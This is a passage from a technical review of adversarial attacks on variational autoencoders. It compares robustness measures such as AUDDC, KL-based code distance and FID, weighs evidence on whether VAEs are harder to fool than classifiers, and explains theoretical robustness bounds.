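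The two rates can differ completely. When Kos and colleagues used the classifier attack on MNIST to turn 9s into 4s, the success rate was 100% ignoring the target and 0% for the target itself. Results also depend heavily on the source and target digits, which a single average would hide. The same attack turned 1s into 0s about 78% of the time but 0s into 1s only about 1% of the time.

A targeted success rate of 0% doesn't prove that an attack failed. In one test of the latent attack, Kos and colleagues used a single image of an 8 as the target. Targeted success was 0% for every starting digit, but untargeted success, which counts any change of label, was 100% for every digit except 0, where it was also 0%. Most likely, the classifier labelled all the reconstructions 0, which counts as no change for a starting 0 and as a change to the wrong digit for the rest. The attack may well have matched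 the target's latent code, but with a target image that the model or the classifier handled badly. When Kos and colleagues instead used the average code of all the 8s in the training set as the target, targeted success ranged from 12% to 100%.

This approach needs labelled data, so it can't be used for images without natural classes, such as faces. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also object that it doesn't measure what the attacker wants, since an attacker aiming for one specific image of a 0 gets credit for any 0.

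Classifiers can also measure how much an attack on a VAE harms a larger system that uses it. Willetts and colleagues trained classifiers on a VAE's latent codes or on its reconstructions, then attacked the VAE using targets with a different label. On SVHN, the accuracy of a classifier trained on a standard VAE's latent codes fell from 72% to 15%.

The size of such a drop depends on the classifier as well as the VAE. On reconstructions from that VAE, a simple fully connected network's accuracy fell from 52% to 17%, while a convolutional network's fell from 67% to 13%. The simple network lost fewer points largely because its accuracy was lower to begin with. The attacker in these tests targeted only the VAE's codes. An attacker who also used the classifier's gradients could probably reduce its accuracy further.

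### The area under the distortion-distortion curve

A success rate or a distance describes attacks at particular perturbation sizes, so if one model's attacked images have changed more than another's, it isn't clear which model is more robust. Tabacof and colleagues therefore plotted attacks over a range of sizes and compared the graphs by eye. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues summarized each graph as a single number, the area under the distortion-distortion curve (AUDDC).

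For one original image and one target, the calculation works like this:

1. Run the attack 51 times with different values of C.
2. For each attack, record how much the input changed and how far the output is from the target, both as L2 distances.
3. Rescale both distances so that they normally run from 0 to 1.
4. Plot each attack as a point, join the points with straight lines and calculate the area underneath.

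The rescaling makes results from different images and models comparable. The horizontal position is

‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x_target − x‖

so 0 means no change to the input, and 1 means a change as large as replacing the original with the target outright. The vertical position is

(‖x̂′ − x_target‖ − ‖x̂_target − x_target‖) / (‖x̂ − x_target‖ − ‖x̂_target − x_target‖)

where x̂_target is the model's own reconstruction of the target. Here 1 means that the attack achieved nothing, and 0 means that the output is as close to the target as the model can normally get.

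Suppose the attacks on one pair of images give the points (0, 1), (0.3, 0.4), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0). The area consists of three strips:

- from 0 to 0.3: 0.3 × (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.21
- from 0.3 to 0.5: 0.2 × (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.04
- from 0.5 to 1: 0

The area under the distortion-distortion curve (AUDDC) is 0.25. An area closer to 1 means the model is more resistant, because the output stays far from the target even when the attacker changes the input a lot. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues averaged the area over 20 pairs of images for each dataset.

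The AUDDC requires no labels and no definition of a successful attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also tried other summaries of the graphs, such as the slope of a fitted line, but the area better matched their visual impression of how well the models resisted attacks.

Reducing a curve to one number loses information. The curve through (0, 1), (0.1, 0.4) and (1, 0) also has an area of 0.25 under it, but a change of 0.1 takes the output 60% of the way to the target, compared with 20% on the earlier curve. The earlier model is therefore the better choice if barely visible changes are the concern, even though both models have the same AUDDC.

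The area also depends heavily on the attack. For a VAE that draws its output in 16 steps, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measured an AUDDC of 0.96 on SVHN under the latent attack, which alone would suggest the model is almost immune, but only 0.34 under the output attack.

Finally, the rescaling works badly for a VAE that reconstructs images poorly. If a model reconstructs everything as nearly the same blur, the denominator used to calculate the vertical position is close to zero, so tiny differences between outputs look large on the graph. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by tuning each model until its ordinary reconstructions were good.

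### When codes and reconstructions disagree

The 2021 study by Kuzina and colleagues measured codes and reconstructions in the same attacks, and the two sets of results conflict.

Its first experiment used Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Kuzina and colleagues trained β-VAEs with five values of β, the weight on the KL term, ranging from 0.5 to 10. Earlier work had suggested that a higher β makes a VAE more robust. For each model, they paired 50 original images with 10 targets to produce 500 attacked images, keeping the norm of each change to at most 1. They also produced 300 images per model with untargeted attacks.

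The encoders became more robust as β increased, as measured by Ω. But the attacked images still decoded to something closer to the target than to the original, and the attacker didn't need to make more visible changes to achieve this. The untargeted attacks showed a similar pattern, with successful attacks even at large β.

This is probably because a higher β pulls every approximate posterior towards the prior. In these models, the average KL divergence from the prior fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10. Posteriors that are all close to the prior are also close to one another, so an attack can replace a shirt's code with a shoe's and still produce only a small Ω. Dividing Ω by the KL divergence between the clean codes of the original and the target would correct for at least part of this effect.

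In the second experiment, the attacks on NVAE's faces worked best when they matched only the top levels of the target's code. The table below lists Ω beside the MS-SSIM scores from those attacks.

| Levels matched | Ω | MS-SSIM: attacked and target reconstructions | MS-SSIM: attacked and original reconstructions | MS-SSIM: attacked input and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
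| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

The eight-level attack was by far the most damaging as measured by Ω, but the weakest as judged by the reconstructions. Some of this discrepancy may arise because Kuzina and colleagues define the posterior in these attacks as covering only the levels that the attack tries to match, so Ω probably adds up more terms for the eight-level attack. But even if Ω covered the same levels every time, it would give the same weight to a change in fine detail as to a change in the overall face. The more successful attacks copied the target's broad features, such as the direction of the face, the hairstyle and the smile.

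Attacks can leave traces that people don't see. In a separate check, Kuzina and colleagues calculated an anomaly score, a version of the negative ELBO that replaces the posteriors of some levels with the prior. The attacked faces scored as more anomalous than the real ones no matter how many levels the researchers replaced. The score could help a user detect attacks, but the attacker wasn't trying to keep it low. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, could include the score in its loss.

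Together, the two experiments suggest that code distances aren't enough to show that a VAE is robust. These distances are still useful when another system reads the codes directly, but researchers need to measure the reconstructions to support a claim about what the user sees. Under one such measure, r-robustness, a VAE is robust if a perturbed input's reconstruction stays within a distance r of the clean input's reconstruction more than half the time.

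### Scoring whole sets of images with FID

Researchers who work on image generators often want to know whether the pictures look realistic, which none of the measures above can tell them. The standard score for this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones:

1. Feed both sets into Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
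2. For each image, take the 2,048 numbers in the layer just before the classification, which serve as a summary of its visual features.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each set.
4. Calculate the distance between the two Gaussians.

With means μ_r and μ_g and covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g for the real and generated sets, the formula is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 3 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and the generated images have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better, and identical sets score 0.

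FID can't score a single attacked image, because it requires a covariance, which can't be estimated from one image. Researchers typically use 50,000 images per set. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) had to add an image to 49,999 others to find out which parts of it affected the score.

FID also doesn't measure whether each output matches its input. Suppose an attack makes a VAE reconstruct every 7 as a clean 0 and every 0 as a clean 7. If the set contains equally many of both, its overall statistics barely change and the FID stays low, although every reconstruction is wrong. A robustness test that uses FID therefore also needs a measure that compares individual images.

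*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, the 2025 work on Stable Diffusion's VAE, uses both FID and CLIP similarity. CLIP is a neural network trained to match pictures with captions, and similar CLIP features indicate that two pictures show similar things. The tests compare the original generation results with edits of images that contain protective perturbations.

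FID is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because it relies on an ordinary image classifier. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) changed each ImageNet picture slightly to move its Inception features as far as possible from their original values. No pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pictures looked the same to a person. The FID between the original and altered sets rose from 0 to 7,929.

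They also did the reverse, adjusting images of random noise until each one's Inception features matched those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05, which would normally indicate almost perfect realism.

Alfarra and colleagues found that retraining Inception to resist adversarial perturbations makes the score much harder to manipulate. With one such network, an attack that had previously produced a score of 7,929 produced only 4.5. The modified score, called R-FID, still rose steadily when they added visible noise or blur to the pictures. R-FID can still be manipulated, however, and reached about 265 when they allowed changes of up to 0.03.

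Someone attacking a VAE normally has no reason to also attack Inception, so errors this large seem unlikely to happen by accident. Smaller errors occur without an attacker. ImageNet has no category for human faces, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID scores for generated faces depended more on surrounding objects, such as bow ties and seat belts, than on the faces.

To see how much this matters, they generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2 and picked 50,000 of them to minimise FID, without changing any image or the generator. On five datasets, the selection reduced FID by 42% to 72%, but they saw no clear improvement in the pictures. A version of FID that uses CLIP's features fell by only 4% to 11%.

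The problem also affects comparisons between real models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, a generator trained using a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet images. The two had similar FIDs on faces, but Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP-based FID was worse.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that FID is still useful for detecting large failures and for tracking one model during training, but they recommend confirming any improvement with features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet. The same precaution makes sense when a defence changes how a VAE is trained, because a small difference in FID could come from the training method rather than from better images.

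### The measures side by side

| Measure | Result that suggests robustness | What it requires | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance between clean and attacked codes | Low | Encoder | Depends on the arbitrary scale of the code |
| KL divergence between clean and attacked codes (Ω) | Low | Encoder with a posterior variance | Wide or crowded posteriors make large changes look small |
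| Attacker's final loss | High | Encoder and a target | Depends on posterior variance, C and the number of levels |
| Pixel distance to the clean reconstruction | Low | Encoder and decoder | Can rate a small shift as worse than a missing stroke |
| MS-SSIM between clean and attacked reconstructions | High | Encoder and decoder | Hard to interpret without a baseline for unrelated images |
| Negative log-likelihood of the target | High | Decoder likelihood and a target | Rewards models that draw the target badly even without an attack |
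| Success ignoring the target | Low | Labels and a classifier | Counts any wrong label, including classifier errors |
| Targeted success | Low | Labels, a classifier and a target class | One badly chosen target image can reduce it to zero |
| Accuracy on a downstream task | High, with a small drop | Labels and a trained downstream model | A weak classifier has less accuracy to lose |
| AUDDC | Close to 1 | Many attacks per pair of images | Depends on the attack and hides the curve's shape |
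| FID of attacked outputs | Low | Large sets of images and Inception-V3 | Doesn't detect wrong but realistic outputs, and is easy to manipulate |

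## Are variational autoencoders harder to fool than classifiers?

Tabacof and colleagues concluded in 2016 that autoencoders are much harder to fool than classifiers, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues agreed two years later. In 2019, Willetts and colleagues described VAEs as vulnerable because attackers can make them reconstruct an image they choose. These descriptions are compatible, because the early attacks did pull reconstructions towards the chosen image but had to change the input much more than an attack on a classifier usually does. The larger changes could mean that VAEs resist attacks better, or that the attacks were weak and had a harder goal.

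### A nearly linear trade-off

Tabacof and colleagues ran the latent attack on VAEs trained on MNIST and SVHN, with codes of 20 and 100 dimensions. They picked 25 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair with 100 values of the penalty C, from about a millionth to about a million. For each attack, they recorded how much the input had changed and how far the reconstruction still was from the target. They averaged 100 samples per attack because a VAE's output is random.

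Tabacof and colleagues found that the distance between the reconstruction and the target fell almost linearly as the input changed more, then levelled off once the altered image's code essentially matched the target's. They had hoped to find a sudden drop, where a slightly larger change to the input would make the reconstruction jump to the target. Changes as small as those that fool classifiers barely affected the reconstructions, and producing a close copy of the target required heavily distorting the input. By tuning C by hand, they could find compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

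A model is more resistant if its line levels off later, because the attacker had to change more of the image. By this measure, the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models. Tabacof and colleagues suggest that larger, more complex models are easier to attack, but the SVHN models also differed in architecture and in the kind of picture they had to reconstruct, so the cause isn't clear.

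### Why classifiers seem to fail suddenly

Tabacof and colleagues then attacked classifiers on the same two datasets. The probability of the wrong label stayed low as the perturbation grew, then rose sharply over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. This looked very different from the steady trade-off in autoencoders.

However, a classifier's probabilities come from a final step that converts raw scores, called logits, into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Tabacof and colleagues undid this step with the formula

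logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and the sudden jump turned into a nearly straight line. Inside the classifier, each gain for the attacker also required a proportional increase in distortion.

Suppose a classifier chooses between a 7 and a 0, and the logit for the 7 falls steadily from 6 to −6 as the perturbation grows from 0 to 1:

| Perturbation size | Logit for the 7 | Probability of the 7 |
|---|---|---|
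| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| 0.75 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% |

The logit falls at a constant rate throughout the perturbation, but the probability falls by less than five percentage points over the first quarter and by 54 between 0.4 and 0.6.

This normalisation never changes which label has the highest score, so the label in the example flips at 0.5 with or without it. Tabacof and colleagues argue that normalisation helps the attacker because it turns a modest change in the logits into a large change in the probabilities, which is true for an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer. The failure is abrupt because the classifier has to pick a single label, whereas a VAE can output a smudge at the halfway point between a 7 and a 0.

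The MNIST VAE also converts raw scores into a probability for each pixel, but its trade-off was still nearly linear. This is probably because different pixels flip at different perturbation sizes, so the whole picture changes gradually.

The logit result explains the shape of the two trade-offs but not why classifiers need less distortion, since a straight line can be steep or shallow. The graphs don't explain the difference either, because Tabacof and colleagues divided the autoencoder distortions by the distance between the original and the target, but left the classifier distortions unscaled and centred them on the point where the label flips.

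### A chosen picture is a harder goal than a chosen label

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an attack on a classifier often needs to control only one or two output values, while a targeted attack on an autoencoder has to control a whole image.

Suppose an encoder produces 20 numbers, and each depends on a separate direction in pixel space with a multiplier of 5. If the target's code differs by 2 in one dimension, the attacker needs a change with an L2 norm of 0.4. If it differs by 2 in all 20 dimensions, the attacker needs 20 such changes at right angles to one another, which together have a norm of

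0.4 × √20 ≈ 1.8

If a classifier's label depends on a single score with the same multiplier, an attacker needs a distortion of only 0.4 to move that score by 2. The attack on the VAE therefore needs about 4.5 times as much distortion, even though the encoder is just as sensitive in every direction. The attacker may also need to move the classifier's score only slightly past the midpoint, but has to move the VAE's encoding most of the way to the target's to produce a convincing copy.

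The disadvantage mostly disappears if the attacker only wants to ruin the reconstruction, because an untargeted attack can put the whole change into the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive.

### No convincing attack without visible changes

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, adding CelebA to the two earlier datasets. They attacked a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW, a VAE that draws its output over several steps. They tested DRAW with 1 or 16 steps, and with and without its attention mechanism, which lets it work on one patch of the image at a time. They also varied the size of the code and ran both latent and output attacks, which gave 72 combinations in total. For each combination, they averaged the results over 20 image pairs, using the same pairs for every model on a given dataset.

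No attack reconstructed the target well without immediately visible changes to the input. This was judged by eye and illustrated with five random pairs per dataset, with one medium-sized attack for each.

The scores support this claim for the ordinary VAEs. If the trade-off is a straight line that reaches the target at a distortion h, the AUDDC is the area of a triangle, h/2. The fully connected VAE had an AUDDC of 0.19 on SVHN, so h would be 0.38. The attacker would then have to change the input by 38% of the distance between the two pictures, which a person would easily notice.

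But Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues didn't attack any classifiers, so their comparison relies on published results for other models. They also tested only targeted attacks, which are at a disadvantage in that comparison.

Later attacks on bigger models weaken the claim about visibility. Kuzina and colleagues' best attack on NVAE barely changed the input, but the reconstruction no longer showed the original face, though it wasn't an exact copy of the target face.

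Autoencoders could still have some built-in resistance.

*Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) argues that autoencoders are harder to fool because they rely on features that are hard to attack. However, it mainly studies autoencoders as a defence against adversarial attacks, rather than whether an attacker can corrupt the reconstruction. *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020) takes the opposite view and calls adversarial examples for autoencoders unsurprising, because ordinary training does nothing to limit how strongly the output responds to small input changes.

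### Why the strongest attack matters

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' most resistant model was DRAW with attention and 16 steps. Its scores depended heavily on the attack, as their AUDDC results show (closer to 1 means more resistant):

| Model | MNIST: latent | MNIST: output | SVHN: latent | SVHN: output | CelebA: latent | CelebA: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
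| Convolutional VAE | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| DRAW, no attention, 1 step | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| DRAW, attention, 1 step | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| DRAW, no attention, 16 steps | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| DRAW, attention, 16 steps | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

DRAW with attention and 16 steps scored between 0.91 and 0.97 under latent attacks but only between 0.34 and 0.69 under output attacks. Without attention, the 16-step model scored at least 0.71 under latent attacks and at most 0.29 under output attacks. On each dataset, its score under output attacks was only 0.02 above the fully connected VAE's lower score, so most of this model's apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

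The damage an attack does is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. A model should therefore be judged by the strongest attack anyone has tried, though even that may overestimate how robust the model is.

Averaging over attacks can hide a model's weakness to the stronger one. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report an average score of 0.65 over both attacks for the best DRAW model on SVHN, but an attacker could choose the output attack, for which the score is 0.34. Ideally, researchers should pick the strongest attack separately for each image. If two attacks each succeed on 50 out of 100 images, with no overlap, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all 100.

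DRAW with attention and 16 steps still ranks first if we use each model's lower score, but its lead over the next-best model shrinks to 0.07 on SVHN and 0.05 on CelebA.

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) shows the same problem with radio signals. A VAE reconstructed each signal before a classifier identified its modulation, the way the signal carries data. With a maximum perturbation of 0.1, accuracy was 84% under the one-step fast gradient sign method but 54% under projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within that limit. Testing only the one-step attack would have made the VAE look much safer.

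Researchers who test their own defences have little incentive to look for the strongest attack. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of image compression as a defence for classifiers, says a lack of honest effort is a common pitfall in such tests. It compares several adaptive attacks and reports each compression model's accuracy under the most effective one.

### Weak gradients can look like robustness

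An attack can also fail because its gradient is too weak to follow, which GRILL is designed to fix. To check this explanation, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients. On NVAE and DiffAE, the ordinary attacks' gradients stayed clustered near zero throughout the search, while GRILL's were larger and more varied. GRILL required no more computation per step than an ordinary latent attack, so extra computation per step doesn't explain its advantage.

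In their image examples, ordinary attacks did comparable damage once the perturbation limit was high enough. Weak gradients therefore mainly hide a model's vulnerability to small perturbations. This matters because the argument that VAEs are harder to fool rests on the claim that small perturbations don't work on them.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues added a defence that moves each code towards more probable codes before decoding, and designed the attacks to account for it. The defence reduced the damage overall, but GRILL's advantage over the best ordinary attack grew to as much as 102% on NVAE and 78% on β-VAE.

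These results don't directly overturn the studies from 2016 and 2018. Most of the models in those studies were small, and GRILL made little difference on an undefended β-VAE. GRILL is more likely to matter for the 16-step DRAW model, because the gradient has to pass back through every step, but Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues didn't test that model.

GRILL also doesn't directly apply to models with discrete codes, such as the VQ-VAE, which replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry from a fixed list. In the radio test, a VQ-VAE kept accuracy above 95% under both attacks for small to medium perturbations. That could be real robustness, but choosing the nearest entry also blocks the ordinary gradient, because a tiny change in the code usually doesn't change which entry is nearest. A convincing test would need an attack that works around this step.

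### Are VAEs more robust than ordinary autoencoders?

If the randomness in a VAE's code protects it, a VAE should be harder to attack than a deterministic autoencoder, which gives each image a single fixed code. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, state that it is, but tested only VAEs.

Tabacof and colleagues tested both VAEs and deterministic autoencoders and found VAEs slightly more resistant to changes in the input image. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, found the opposite when they attacked the code instead of the image. They compared models that had the same training objective and differed only in the encoder, which output a code directly in the deterministic models and a mean and standard deviation in the VAEs. The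 deterministic models were more robust, which is somewhat surprising because a VAE's decoder is trained on noisy codes.

Both findings can be true, since an attack on the latent code tests only the decoder. Neither shows that a VAE's randomness protects it much.

The subgroup study is more useful for showing how much robustness varies within a single model. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues trained β-VAEs on CelebA with β set to 1, 5 and 10. They ran untargeted attacks on 60 training images each of young men, old men, young women and old women, and measured how much the reconstructions changed.

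Reconstructions of old women were the most vulnerable. The model with β = 5 was the most robust overall, but the gap between groups remained. Old women were the smallest group in the data, which probably contributed. But group size can't fully explain the gap, because reconstructions of women as a whole were less robust than those of men, even though CelebA contains more women.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also checked whether classifiers could still recognise each person's gender and age from the reconstruction. These are the accuracies for β = 5:

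| Group | Gender: clean | Gender: attacked | Age: clean | Age: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 93% | 82% | 65% | 68% |
| Old men | 98% | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Young women | 97% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Old women | 90% | 78% | 90% | 77% |

Age accuracy fell by 13 points for old women and by no more than about 3 points for any other group. In several examples, the attack moved an old woman's code into a region full of young women's codes, and the decoder produced a younger face. But with 60 images per group, 13 points is only eight images. The pattern also depends on the measure and the model, since gender accuracy at β = 5 fell most for old men, and age accuracy at β = 1 fell most for young women.

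Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues deliberately used visible perturbations, so their study can't show whether VAEs resist small ones. They justified this choice by citing the 2018 finding that autoencoders are more resilient than classifiers, so their results don't independently support that finding.

### What a fair comparison would need

Existing evidence suggests that an attacker must distort the input more to make a VAE output a particular image than to make a classifier output a particular label. It doesn't establish that VAEs are more robust when the attacker's goals are equally demanding. To test that, researchers would need to attack both models on the same data, measure distortion with the same norm, and define success as equivalent harm for both.

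Robustness varied widely between datasets and between groups of faces, so a comparison should test the VAE and the classifier on the same images, preferably with encoders of similar size and design.

The measure of distortion matters because a distortion of 0.3 can mean 30% of the distance to a target image, an L2 norm of 0.3 or a change of 0.3 to a single pixel. On MNIST, Kos and colleagues' latent attack changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.105, while Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small classifier's accuracy to 0% with changes of about 0.06. The first figure is less than twice the second, but the models and goals were different, and Kos and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest change that would work.

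The gap is much larger in the GRILL experiments. On ImageNet photographs, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used maximum pixel changes of 0.05 to 0.09 for a deterministic autoencoder and 0.0005 to 0.0009 for Gemma 3, a model that describes images in words. They chose both ranges to balance damage against visibility. But the autoencoder perturbation had to work on many images, while each Gemma 3 perturbation only had to work on one. The damage is also hard to compare, because the autoencoder produces a picture and Gemma 3 produces a description.

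Equivalent harm is the hardest condition to meet. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, noted that the field had no formal definition of a robust VAE and proposed one, r-robustness. It limits how far the reconstruction may move, but doesn't establish what distance is as bad as a wrong label.

For images of digits, researchers could ask people to read the VAE's reconstructions. An untargeted attack would succeed on the VAE if people no longer saw the original digit, and on the classifier if the label changed. Targeted attacks on either model would aim for the same chosen digit, though the VAE's version could be in any handwriting. Researchers could then plot the success rate against the L2 norm of the perturbation, using the strongest attack they could find for each model and image.

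## What makes a latent code sensitive to small input changes?

A change to a VAE's input passes through the encoder and then the decoder before it reaches the reconstruction. Willetts and colleagues argue that a small perturbation can do serious damage only if at least one of the two networks greatly amplifies small changes to its input.

In a linear model, the effects of the encoder and decoder multiply. If the encoder multiplies a pixel by 5 and the decoder multiplies the code by 10, a change of 0.01 to the pixel moves the code by 0.05 and the output by 0.5. If the decoder multiplies by 0.2 instead, the output changes by 0.01, the same as the input. A steep encoder is therefore harmless if the decoder is flat enough to compensate. The overall multiplier can't be close to zero everywhere, because the VAE has to reproduce the differences between images. The attacker looks for directions in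 which this multiplier is much larger than 1.

### Codes that work like a lookup table

Willetts and colleagues explain the problem by imagining a VAE with almost no noise in its codes. A powerful enough decoder can then distinguish codes that are extremely close together, so training does not directly encourage the model to give similar images similar codes. The model works like a lookup table, where each code retrieves the right image but nearby codes may retrieve unrelated ones. For example, a 7 might have the code 1.20 and a 0 the code 1.21, in which case an attacker who can move the code by 0.01 can turn the 7 into a 0.

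A nearly noiseless VAE also leaves the same kind of gaps between its codes as an ordinary autoencoder. During training, the decoder receives codes distributed according to the aggregate posterior, which is the average of the approximate posteriors over all training images. If every approximate posterior is a narrow spike, the aggregate posterior has empty regions between the spikes.

Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, attribute gaps in the latent space to the ELBO. The encoder can't fully satisfy both the reconstruction term and the KL term, so it leaves parts of the prior empty.

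Gaps between the regions of latent space that the decoder was trained on mostly help an untargeted attacker, who only needs the decoder to produce a wrong output. A targeted attacker who wants a specific output, such as a convincing image of the digit 0, has to move the code into a region where the decoder has learned to produce it.

### How noise protects a code

Suppose an encoder multiplies a single pixel by 5 to get the mean code, so an attacker who changes that pixel by 0.2 shifts the mean by 1. If the clean and attacked posteriors both have a standard deviation σ of 0.1, their means are ten standard deviations apart, the KL divergence between them is 50, and they share less than a millionth of their area. If σ is 1, the KL divergence is only 0.5, and they share about 62% of their area.

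The protection comes from what the decoder learned in training, not from the smaller divergence itself, since the mean code moves by 1 in both cases. With σ = 1, about 95% of the codes the decoder received for this image were within 2 of the mean, so it had to learn to draw a 7 from a code that had shifted by 1. With σ = 0.1, nearly all of them were within 0.2 of the mean, so a shift of 1 takes the code far outside that range, either into a gap or into the region used for another image.

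Adding noise during training forces nearby codes to decode to similar images. Adding noise to a trained VAE wouldn't do this, because the decoder's weights would stay the same.

### r-robustness and the robustness margin

To turn this argument into a guarantee, researchers need to define how much a reconstruction may change. They can require a classifier's label to stay the same, but almost any change to the input changes a reconstruction slightly, and sampling changes it even without an attack.

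The r-robustness criterion of Camuto and colleagues therefore allows the reconstruction to move, as long as it usually stays within a distance r. In symbols, a model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ of the image x if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ > r)

For a VAE, the distance is measured from the reconstruction of the clean image's mean code. The robustness margin is the largest L2 norm below which every perturbation leaves the model r-robust. If a VAE has a margin of 0.5 for a particular image of a 7, it stays r-robust under every perturbation of that image with a norm below 0.5.

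The margin depends on the choice of r. In one of their MNIST tests, Camuto and colleagues used r = 4, the L2 distance produced by switching 16 pixels between black and white. A change of that size could be spread harmlessly along the edge of a digit, or it could remove part of a stroke.

If r is too small, the noise in the code breaks the condition before the attacker does anything. Camuto and colleagues give a formula for an r that avoids this:

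r > √(2 × the total variance that the noise causes in the output)

They call this a necessary condition, but the inequality behind their proof only shows that such an r is sufficient. If the output is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, their formula requires an r above 1.41, although more than half of the outputs fall within 0.68 of the mean. The formula also approximates the decoder as linear, so it is most accurate when the noise is small.

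### A lower bound on the margin

Finding the margin exactly would mean checking every possible perturbation. Camuto and colleagues instead derive a lower bound:

margin ≥ σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖_F + higher-order terms

- σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in any dimension of the code.
- p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when nobody has changed the image.
- Φ⁻¹(p) converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1.28 when p is 0.9.
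- J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of its sensitivities to each pixel. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The proof covers the worst possible decoder, for which the codes that decode acceptably all lie on one side of a straight boundary. The attacker pushes the codes towards that boundary along the dimension in which they vary least. If 90% of the codes start on the safe side, the attacker must shift them by 1.28 standard deviations to leave only half there. Dividing by the Jacobian's norm converts this shift in the code into a change in the pixels.

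For the encoder that multiplies its pixel by 5, with p = 0.9, the bound is

- 0.1 × 1.28 / 5 ≈ 0.026 when σ = 0.1
- 1 × 1.28 / 5 ≈ 0.26 when σ = 1

Only the noisier VAE has a guarantee against the change of 0.2.

The bound assumes that the code has a single level and that its approximate posterior is a Gaussian with a separate variance for each dimension. It also assumes that the VAE is r-robust before the attack and that the perturbation changes the mean code but not the standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues checked this last assumption by attacking 25 images per VAE on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and found that most of the damage came from the change in the mean.

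They also treat the encoder as linear near the image. For networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, this approximation is exact until the perturbation crosses into another piece. Beyond that point, its error can be large.

The Frobenius norm makes the bound looser than necessary. If 20 code dimensions each respond to a separate pixel with a multiplier of 5, the Frobenius norm is about 22, but no perturbation grows by more than a factor of 5. Using the largest amplification factor instead would make the guaranteed margin about 4.5 times larger.

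### Does the bound predict measured robustness?

To test the bound, Camuto and colleagues measured the margins of five separately trained VAEs on each of the three datasets, using 25 images per dataset. They started with perturbations of norm 10, ran maximum damage attacks with several restarts, and reduced the norm until most sampled reconstructions stayed within r. They found a "near-linear relationship" between the bound and the measured margins, and described the bound as relatively tight. *The Adversarial Robustness of VAEs*, Camuto's summary, adds that the bound was a valid lower bound on all three datasets.

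This supports using the bound to compare VAEs, at least of the kind tested. It is weaker evidence that the bound is a guarantee, because the measured margin is too large whenever the attack misses the worst perturbation. The measured margin does track the damage, though, since images with larger margins also lost less likelihood under attack.

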